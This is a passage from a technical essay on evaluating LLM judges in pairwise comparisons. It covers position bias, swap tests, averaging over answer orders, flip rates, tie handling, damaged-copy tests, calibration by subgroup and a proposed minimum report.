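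With a random order, the evaluator can test the raw judge by running a sample of pairs again in the other order. Shaik and colleagues try to avoid this second call by training a simple classifier to predict a flip from the model's internal activations in one order, which requires access to those activations.

The swap test is also uninformative under the tie-on-flip rule, which declares a tie when the two orders give different verdicts. As with averaging, the rule uses the same two verdicts whichever order comes first, so it returns the same result.

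Each run draws new random samples, so the final verdict can change from one run to the next. Under the tie-on-flip rule, the judge in the running example picks X 27% of the time, picks Y 7% of the time and declares a tie 66% of the time. Two independent runs therefore disagree 49% of the time, whether or not the evaluator swaps the input between them.

Ranking judges by this disagreement can put them in the wrong order. Under the same rule, a judge with no position bias that prefers X with probability 0.6 in both orders disagrees with itself 61% of the time. A judge that always picks the first slot records a tie every time and never disagrees with itself, so it looks the most stable of the three judges even though it is the least useful.

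The rerun measures something close to what Yagubyan calls intra-judge consistency, the stability of verdicts when the question, answers, prompt and settings all stay fixed. Yagubyan lists the order of the answers among those settings. For an averaged judge, the order is no longer a setting, so swapping the answers just repeats the same evaluation.

**Label priors and batch calibration.** These corrections only move a threshold, so verdicts can still flip when a pair is swapped, and the number of flips remains informative. The direction of the flips becomes less informative, because the correction sets the threshold to offset the judge's average lean.

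A flip under these methods can also come from how the evaluator reads the label probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied the common shortcut of reading them at the first token, before the judge has written anything. Three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a first-token verdict on those pairs returned whichever answer came first. The shortcut overstated position bias in every condition tested. It shifted the measured bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

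Accuracy may have changed little because the judge's written verdicts on those pairs were near chance, and a reading that always returns the first answer is also right half the time. Villuri and colleagues recommend that any report of position bias also include how often the judge starts with a verdict token, which can be measured without gold labels.

PINE changes the model's architecture and produces one verdict in one run, so an evaluator has no second verdict to compare it with. The evaluator can run the unmodified model in both orders, but any change in verdict would then come from a different model from the one in use. Swapping the labels "A" and "B" can still test PINE itself.

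A judge that scores one answer at a time also always passes the swap test, because each prompt contains only one answer and there is no order to swap. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its judge of this type as consistent by design.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pairwise judges with a reward for consistency, which the judge earns only by picking the better answer in both orders. A judge that is consistently wrong earns nothing, whereas the permutation-aware reward would give it some credit.

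A judge trained for consistency can still fail a swap test. The smaller J1 model was right in both orders on 42.0% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 32.3% for the Llama model it started from. On the other 58%, it either flipped or was wrong in both orders. But a low flip rate is weaker evidence of quality in such a judge than in one without that training, since the training may have produced the consistency directly.

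### SAGE before and after combining the orders

SAGE, the test suite introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, shows why it matters when the two verdicts on a pair are combined. It contains 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. The paper calls this a symmetrised protocol, but it keeps the two verdicts on each pair separate.

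SAGE's first metric, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which the judge gives different results in the two orders, including changes from a win to a tie. IPI is therefore a flip rate for the raw judge. If SAGE combined the two verdicts before computing IPI, the result would be zero for all thirteen models tested.

The second metric, weak total order violation (TOV), measures contradictions across a whole set of answers, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

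In practice, TOV mostly counts the same flips as IPI. A ranking gives each pair a single result, so every inconsistent pair needs at least one change, and TOV must be at least 15 × IPI. The table applies this bound to five models on the harder half of SAGE, where the same model wrote all six answers.

| Judge | IPI | TOV | Changes that flips require | Remaining changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
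| GPT-5 Chat | 0.436 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.460 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.502 | 7.87 | 7.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 |

Across all thirteen models, flips account for 89% to 98% of TOV on this set.

This also weakens SAGE's explanation of the inconsistency, "situational preference", which means that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers. That would produce contradictions between pairs, but most of the contradictions are within a pair, where the judge sees the same two answers both times. Giving the judge a fixed list of criteria for each question did lower IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, so criteria matter somewhat. But TOV fell by less than the drop in flips alone would imply, which suggests that contradictions between pairs did not become rarer.

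Combining the orders does not reduce TOV to zero, because an averaged judge can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Combining them can also create new contradictions. Suppose A beats B in both orders, but the verdicts on A against C and B against C flip when the order is swapped. The raw verdicts need only two changes to fit the ranking A, B, C. The tie-on-flip rule makes C tie with both A and B even though A beats B, which no ranking allows. The last column of the table is therefore not the averaged judge's TOV, which an evaluator would have to compute from the combined verdicts.

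Such a check would be informative, because *Who can we trust?* reports that on two datasets, without gold labels, its model also gives higher reliability estimates to judges whose preferences rarely form cycles. But the check would still miss two of the four judges above. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers consistently by length, and one that always declares a tie ranks them all equal, so both have an IPI and a TOV of zero even before averaging. The judge that always picks the first slot has the worst possible IPI, 1, and a TOV of 15, but the tie-on-flip rule reduces both to zero.

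### Reliable on reruns, biased on swaps

Repeating the same input to check a judge's reliability does not make up for the lost swap test. Norman and colleagues use the term "consistency–bias paradox" for judges that combine test–retest reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. They predicted that at least one judge would do so, and two did.

| Judge | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
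|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

A judge that always picks slot A gives the same verdict on every rerun and has the largest possible position bias, so consistent verdicts don't rule out position bias.

The position-bias column needs to be read with caution. It is supposed to show how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. If a judge must choose a winner, that distance cannot exceed half the flip rate, so a bias of 0.192 would require flips on at least 38% of pairs, but the reported rate is 18.9%. The mismatch could occur if ties were counted as losses for the first slot, or if the column reports the gap between the two slots' shares of wins. The flip rates are easier to interpret and support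 the same conclusion.

Norman and colleagues' results also show that flip rate is a better guide to a judge's accuracy than test–retest reliability. For the 17 judges with both figures on JudgeBench, the rank correlation between flip rate and chance-corrected agreement with the gold labels works out at −0.89. For test–retest reliability it is only 0.37. Part of the first correlation is automatic, because when a judge flips from one winner to the other, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Still, someone choosing among these judges without gold labels would do well to pick the one that flips least, and would learn much less from reruns.

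An averaged Qwen 3 8B would have zero swap discrepancy by construction, and its reruns would nearly always agree because the raw judge has so little noise. Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone deploys a judge: correct agreement for chance, swap positions, repeat the runs, use at least two benchmarks, and check for position bias when reruns agree closely. An averaged judge passes the swap and the position bias check automatically, and the steps that can still expose a bad judge need gold labels.

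### Does the raw judge matter?

A developer might reply that the raw judge's flip rate describes a component users never see. They receive only the averaged verdict, which does not depend on order.

*Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) uses averaging to give trained models a symmetry that the physical problem has but the models lack. Averaging reduces the error if the problem and the training data share the symmetry, and no later test is needed to establish that the output is symmetric. Pairwise judging also has a suitable symmetry, and once the judge averages over both orders of the answers, no chatbot can gain from being shown first.

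The swap test can also expose a programming error in an averaged judge. If the code omits the relabelling step, the judge in the running example gives 0.8 to whichever answer comes first, so its verdict flips when the answers are swapped.

Averaging may hide little about the strongest judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change their verdicts on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs when the order is swapped. *Ideation Arena* (2026), where AI judges compare AI-written research ideas, ranked eleven judges by accuracy in each order, and the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Yet ten of those judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, and GPT-4o did so on only 45.0%. After averaging, all eleven would score 100% on this measure.

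The developer's reply fails because the raw flip rate also carries information about the averaged verdict and about what happens when the procedure changes. Recording it requires no extra calls, since an averaged judge already makes both.

Both the tie-on-flip rule and averaging lose resolution, and a swap test of the final verdict detects neither loss. The tie-on-flip rule turns every flip into a tie, so the raw flip rate shows how often the procedure fails to decide. Under averaging, position bias weakens the response to real differences by a factor of 1 − D². On SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro's two orders disagreed on 7% of pairs when models of very different strength wrote the answers, and on 25% when one model wrote them all. The second case resembles choosing among several attempts by a model in training, where failing to decide does harm. In *LLMAdBench*, judges were inconsistent on an average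 of 28.9% of comparisons when the answers disclosed their advertising and 33.9% when they did not.

The raw rate also helps interpret a finding of "no difference". In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) asked four judges which of two answers sounded more like a named expert. One answer came from an agent with a file compiled from the expert's public work, and the other from an agent with only a one-line description or a profile written from a model's memory. Over 112 pairs, each judged in both orders, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 significantly preferred the answer from the agent without the file. GPT-5.6 Terra Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro found no difference.

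The two judges that found no difference were also the less consistent ones on this question. On engineering tasks, they gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% and 42% of pairs, compared with 58% and 72% for Opus and Grok. Flips pull the vote total towards one half, so a judge that cannot tell the answers apart will score them as equal. Kassis treats the pattern as exploratory, and four judges are too few to establish it. A reader who saw only the averaged votes could not look for it, because averaging hides how often each judge flipped.

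Kassis notes that a provider can change a hosted model's weights without changing its name, and Norman and colleagues limit their results to a five-week window for this reason. A swap test of the averaged judge can't detect this drift because it returns zero before and after any update.

The raw flip rate can reveal the change. Suppose a team keeps 500 fixed pairs and the flip rate rises from 8% to 16% after an update. The rise is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The team now knows that the judge has changed and that the old validation may no longer apply, though it does not yet know whether the new model is worse at recognising quality. For this comparison, the team needs the earlier per-order verdicts, which it may be unable to recreate. *Ideation Arena* left three judges out of its swap analysis because the original endpoints were no longer available.

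Someone may validate a judge with both answer orders but later run it with only one, usually to save money. Even within a single evaluation, Whitehouse and colleagues required the right verdict in both orders on JudgeBench and one other benchmark, but followed earlier work in using one random order on three larger ones.

Randomizing the order balances the slots on average, but each verdict still contains the whole order effect. With a fixed order, the results can be badly wrong. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a judge called RRM-7B on answer pairs with checkable instructions. It scored 75.8% in one order, and reversing every pair moved the score by 46.2 points, which puts the other order at 29.6%. The mean is 52.7%, little better than guessing. An averaged RRM-7B would pass every swap test, so a developer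 who relied on that result and then switched to a single order would have no warning of the order effect.

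## Checks that an averaged judge can still fail

An averaged judge passes the swap test whatever its quality, but other checks can still expose a bad one. Two of them need no further calls to the judge, because they use verdicts that averaging already produces. The others need new answer pairs, and the most expensive also needs human labels.

### Keeping the verdict from each order

Suppose three judges compare a new chatbot with an old one on 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. If a tie counts as half a win, all three give the new chatbot an averaged win rate of 60%.

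| Judge | New chatbot wins both orders | Old chatbot wins both | First slot wins both | Second slot wins both | Tie in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position-biased | 25 | 5 | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| Undecided | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The steady judge decided every pair, while the other two decided only 30 each. The tie-on-flip rule would give those two the same record of 25 wins, 5 losses and 70 ties, although one has a strong position bias and the other has none. An evaluator can tell all three apart by publishing the flip rate, the direction of the flips and the rate of outright ties beside the win rate.

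The log should also contain the judge's full replies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But their program recorded "A" whenever it found no verdict in a first-round reply, and it did not save the replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate rather than from misread first-round replies. In an averaged judge, the same default would record two unreadable replies as two wins for the first slot, which would look exactly like position bias.

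This check costs only storage, but it misses any bias that moves with the answer, such as a preference for length.

### Estimating the position term

The flip counts also give a quick estimate of a judge's position term, β. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the first slot wins both with probability p1(1 − p2), and the second slot wins both with probability (1 − p1)p2. In the log-odds model, the preference for X cancels out of their ratio:

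p1(1 − p2) / [(1 − p1)p2] = e^(2β).

So β is about half the natural logarithm of the ratio of flips towards the first slot to flips towards the second. For the position-biased judge above, that is ½ ln(63/7) = 1.10, so the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time.

BayesJudge, the method of Zhang and colleagues, fits a fuller model that allows for ties. Each pair has a preference θ and a tendency to tie τ, while one position term β applies to all of a judge's verdicts. When X comes first, the probabilities of a win for X, a tie and a win for Y are proportional to

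e^(θ + β), e^τ and e^(−θ − β).

When X comes second, β changes sign. The paired-swap likelihood of a pair is the product of the probabilities of its two verdicts, one from each order. The method fits β to all the pairs together and updates it as new pairs arrive.

In this notation the log-odds of X against Y contain β twice, so each estimate is half the size of the position terms used so far. The shortcut from flip counts becomes a quarter of the logarithm instead of half. Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on SummEval with random sampling switched off:

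| Judge | β from BayesJudge | β from flip counts | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Second slot's share between equal answers, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.15 | 38 | 68 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.58 | 27 | 273 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −1.67 | 1 | 794 | 99% |

The shortcut nearly matches the full model for two of the judges. For Haiku, the shortcut depends on a single flip towards the first slot, so it is very imprecise. Haiku's 99% falls to the 91% reported earlier if ties count and τ is zero.

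Including the position term improved the model's predictions on held-out pairs. It raised the typical probability that the model gave to a pair's labels by 71% in simulation and by 14% on real pairs from SummEval.

To measure how often two answers are equally good, evaluators should let judges and annotators declare ties. If every comparison must have a winner, a 60–40 split fits equally well with no ties and with ties on half the pairs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ties in simulated data with random winners, the estimated share of ties was still about ten percentage points too low after 1,000 pairs.

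BayesJudge fits human labels and judge verdicts together, which makes it a poor test of whether a judge agrees with humans. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised BayesJudge's accuracy in predicting experts' labels from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers' labels from 68.9% to 42.3%. The verdicts shifted BayesJudge's estimate of which answers were better, so the judge's agreement with that estimate is not independent evidence about the judge.

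Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate the order effect separately from agreement with humans. Each judge has its own score for every chatbot, and the log-odds that chatbot i beats chatbot j are

score of i − score of j ± b,

where b is the judge's position term, with a plus sign when i comes first. Human votes produce a separate set of scores. Cai and colleagues applied this to more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, which compared chatbots in both orders on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another benchmark with human preferences.

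The model can sometimes be used to recover b from old logs in which each pair appeared in only one order. Suppose P came first against Q, Q came first against R, and P came first against R. The log-odds from the first two comparisons add up to P − R + 2b, and the log-odds from the third are P − R + b, so the difference is b. This works only if the score differences add up, which need not be assumed if each pair is shown in both orders.

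Fitting the model to averaged scores instead would be slightly wrong. Suppose b is 1.5, P is better than Q by 1.0 in log-odds, and Q is better than R by the same amount. The averaged probabilities correspond to log-odds of 0.62 for each of those comparisons and 1.37 for P against R. One score per chatbot can't fit all three, because the first two log-odds would have to add up to the third, and 0.62 + 0.62 is only 1.24. Cai and colleagues also derive the same loss of sensitivity near equal quality as OSCAR does, a factor of 1 − D².

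Separating the two questions revealed a problem unrelated to order. On the non-English prompts in Chatbot Arena, human votes were incompatible with the scores that the judges shared across all prompts. The statistical test rejected those scores in all 48 random splits of the data where it could be run. It never rejected scores fitted to the non-English prompts alone. The splits overlap, so the 48 rejections count as a single finding, but it shows that a judge can suit one group of users and not another.

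Cai and colleagues left ties out of their model and dropped one more judge because it declared a tie more than half the time. An evaluator who uses this method therefore has to report the tie rate separately, or the least decisive judges will disappear from the results. Both models still count a tendency to favor length or formatting as part of the judge's preference.

### Pairs with a known gap

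A judge that always declares a tie passes every invariance test. To catch it, an evaluator needs pairs on which a tie is wrong. The easiest way to make them is to pair an answer with a deliberately damaged copy that has a wrong number, a reversed claim or a missing step. The evaluator already knows which is better, so the test needs no human label and only two calls per pair, one for each order. A judge that always picks the first answer also fails this test, because its average over the two orders is exactly one half.

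The type of damage affects which judges fail. A judge that prefers longer answers passes when the damage deletes a step, because the damaged copy is shorter, but fails when the damage adds a false sentence. The amount of damage also matters. On Zhao and colleagues' TraceJudgeBench, judges given strict prompts handled equal and plainly wrong answers well but missed moderate differences. An evaluator should therefore use several levels of damage and report wins, ties and losses for each.

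Evaluators often ask a language model to write the bad answers, and that step can fail unnoticed. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had DeepSeek write a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish Wikipedia passages. Three judges then tried to pick the true one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right on 64% of the pairs, compared with 96% on an English benchmark.

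The 32-point gap came from defective answers, which Ballı discovered by reading 20 of the pairs. The program had limited DeepSeek to five tokens, a limit intended for the judges' one-letter verdicts. Of the false answers, 81% were cut-off openings such as "of course", 12% repeated the true answer word for word, and the rest were fragments. The gap had seemed reliable because it had already appeared in a sample of 50 pairs, and it had seemed specific to DeepSeek's writing because it vanished when Gemini wrote the answers. With a higher limit and a stricter prompt, 98.8% of the answers were usable, and GLM was right on all 80 pairs in the new test.

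A larger sample could not have exposed the fault, because it affected every pair. In a known-gap test, the same fault would make a good judge look insensitive, because the judge would correctly call two identical answers a tie.

Ballı describes this with a term from software testing, the "test oracle", which is a mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. Answers sampled from a language model don't come with an oracle, but copies damaged by a fixed rule come with a partial one. Ballı took 50 sentences, replaced the first number in 30, and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged. Comparing the text before and after flagged all 20 unchanged sentences and passed the other 30. But this comparison shows only that a copy differs, not that it is worse, because changing a number irrelevant to the question may leave the answer just as good.

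Someone should therefore read a sample of the pairs, however the evaluator produced them. If a share p of the pairs is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty pair in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reading 13 pairs gives a 99% chance if 30% are faulty, but the same chance requires reading 44 if only 10% are. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 pairs for each combination of model, language and prompt, and reporting the answers' average length and the share of answers that are copies or fragments.

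GLM's perfect score after the correction points to another limit. Pairs that every good judge gets right can be used to identify a useless judge, but not to rank the good ones.

### Transformations outside the average

A judge averaged over answer order can also fail an invariance test that changes something other than order. Yang and colleagues added the same uninformative padding to answers from LLMBar. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for four MiniMax models. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7–14.7% of the MiniMax models'. Averaging over the two orders would remove the order effect but leave the verbosity bias.

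Averaging over a transformation removes its effect on the verdict, but it also means that testing the verdict with that transformation can no longer reveal the judge's bias. In the running example, suppose the judge is biased toward markdown. After averaging over order, X scores 0.60 if both answers are plain, 0.75 if only X has markdown, 0.45 if only Y does, and 0.60 if both do, because the bias cancels. Averaging over all four combinations also gives 0.60, but takes eight calls instead of two. This average is the same whichever formatting the evaluator starts with, so a formatting test of the final verdict can't detect the bias, however strong it is.

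An evaluator who kept the eight raw verdicts could still see the preference in them. To test the final verdict, the evaluator has to leave some transformations out of the average, and should choose them before adjusting the judge. A developer who rewrites the prompt until the judge passes a padding test also weakens that test.

Adding headings or a longer explanation may improve an answer, which swapping the order of the answers can't do. Tests that add them therefore need some human judgments for comparison, as in Soumik's markdown test.

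Ballı's measurements of formatting bias show two more ways a check can mislead. Three judges chose between a correct answer in plain text and the same answer with a bullet point in front. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answer had one or two words and 81% of the time when it had 16 or more. A formatting test on short answers could therefore mislead someone whose judge will read long ones. Ballı also showed the two versions in only one order, so the figures don't separate a preference for formatting from a preference for position. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bulleted version, but it may have been favoring the position where the plain one appeared.

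### Gold labels, group by group

Each check so far tests for a problem the evaluator has thought of. Gold labels can also reveal unexpected problems, especially if the evaluator measures accuracy on separate groups of pairs as well as overall.

Suppose a judge gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on 100 pairs, and humans agree on 80 of them. The judge is calibrated overall. But humans agree 70% of the time on the 50 pairs where it prefers the longer answer, and 90% on the 50 where it prefers the shorter one. The judge is therefore overconfident when it prefers the longer answer and underconfident when it prefers the shorter one, and the two errors cancel in the overall figure.

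*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which uses human labels to correct such errors:

1. The judge sees each pair once and states how confident it is that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. CaLLM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the difference.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad searches these numbers and the stated confidence for groups in which the judge's confidence differs from the human labels.
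4. It adjusts the confidence in those groups.

The evaluator can also name groups directly, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer. If MCGrad has to find a group itself, the correction can fail when the compressed numbers do not capture the judge's errors.

The main tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, and checked every correction on pairs that had played no part in fitting it. To measure calibration error, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* sorts the pairs in a group by confidence, adds up the gaps between label and confidence, and takes the range of the running total. The table gives the error for the worst group defined by answer length:

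| Dataset | Pairs | No correction | Both orders averaged | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 22.5% | 19.3% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.2% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE (human preferences) | 10,200 | 16.1% | 12.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 10.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 15.8% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

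The averaged judge fails this check. Its verdicts no longer depend on order, but most of the error in the length groups remains. CaLLM also raised accuracy over the uncorrected judge by 4.6 points on average. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench.

CaLLM used human labels and averaging did not, so averaging was bound to do worse. Platt scaling is a fairer comparison because it uses the same labels to make one overall correction. It left an error of 18.6% in PKU's length groups, so most of CaLLM's improvement there came from correcting groups separately. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret, because MCGrad takes the content of the answers as input and may partly learn to predict human preferences without relying on the judge. A method that predicts preferences from the content alone would show how much the judge contributes, but the comparison includes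 no such method.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* reports no strong evidence of miscalibration for the CallM judge in 12 of 14 tests covering position, length and model family. By the same threshold, the averaged judge passes 6 tests and the uncorrected judge passes 5. But passing depends heavily on sample size. On MT-Bench, even the uncorrected judge passes all three tests, because 709 pairs are too few to establish an error of 16%. An evaluator with a few hundred labels should report the error and its uncertainty, not just whether the judge passed.

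The averaged judge had calibration errors of 6% to 14% in the groups defined by position, although order cannot affect its scores. The measure covers miscalibration from any cause in those groups, so these errors don't show that the judge is sensitive to order.

If the annotators who provide gold labels favour long answers, a judge with the same bias looks accurate. Agreement between humans gives a useful standard for comparison. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge on PandaLM reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75, against 0.92 for humans. On a set of technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62 and humans only 0.56, so those labels could hardly show whether a judge was better than the annotators. No judge was best on all four of their datasets, which is a reason to collect labels on the task the judge will be used for.

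### A minimum report for one judge

The figures below describe an invented judge that compared a new chatbot with an old one on 500 pairs.

| Figure to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Setup | Exact model version, date, prompt and sampling settings |
| Verdicts | 500 pairs in both orders; 4 of 1,000 replies unreadable and rerun |
| Averaged win rate | 59.3% (95% interval 55.7–62.9%) |
| Flip rate | 20% of pairs |
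| Direction of flips | 80 to the first slot, 20 to the second |
| Ties | 9% of raw verdicts; a win in one order and a tie in the other on 6% of pairs |
| Position term | 0.69 in log-odds (0.45–0.94) |
| Moderately damaged copies | Original won both orders on 71 of 100 pairs |
| Severely damaged copies | Original won both orders on 96 of 100 pairs |
| Inspection of damaged copies | 20 read at each level, none faulty |
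| Markdown against plain text, 100 pairs | Judge chose markdown 68% of the time, humans 55% |
| Padded against original, 100 pairs | Judge chose the padded answer 51% of the time, humans 48% |
| Agreement with human majority, 300 pairs | 78% (73–83%); two humans agreed on 81% |
| Worst group | Judge preferred the longer answer: average confidence 80%, humans agreed on 68% |

The position term, calculated from the flip counts, is ½ ln(80/20). With a term of that size, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 67% of the time, and averaging reduces its sensitivity by about 11%. This reduction may explain a few of the moderately damaged copies the judge missed, but not most of them.

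The checks on damaged copies, formatting, padding and gold labels take 1,400 extra calls, or about $17 at the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, plus the cost of the human judgments. Given the markdown result, if the new chatbot uses more markdown than the old one, part of its lead in win rate may come from formatting, and the evaluator should repeat the comparison with the formatting removed.
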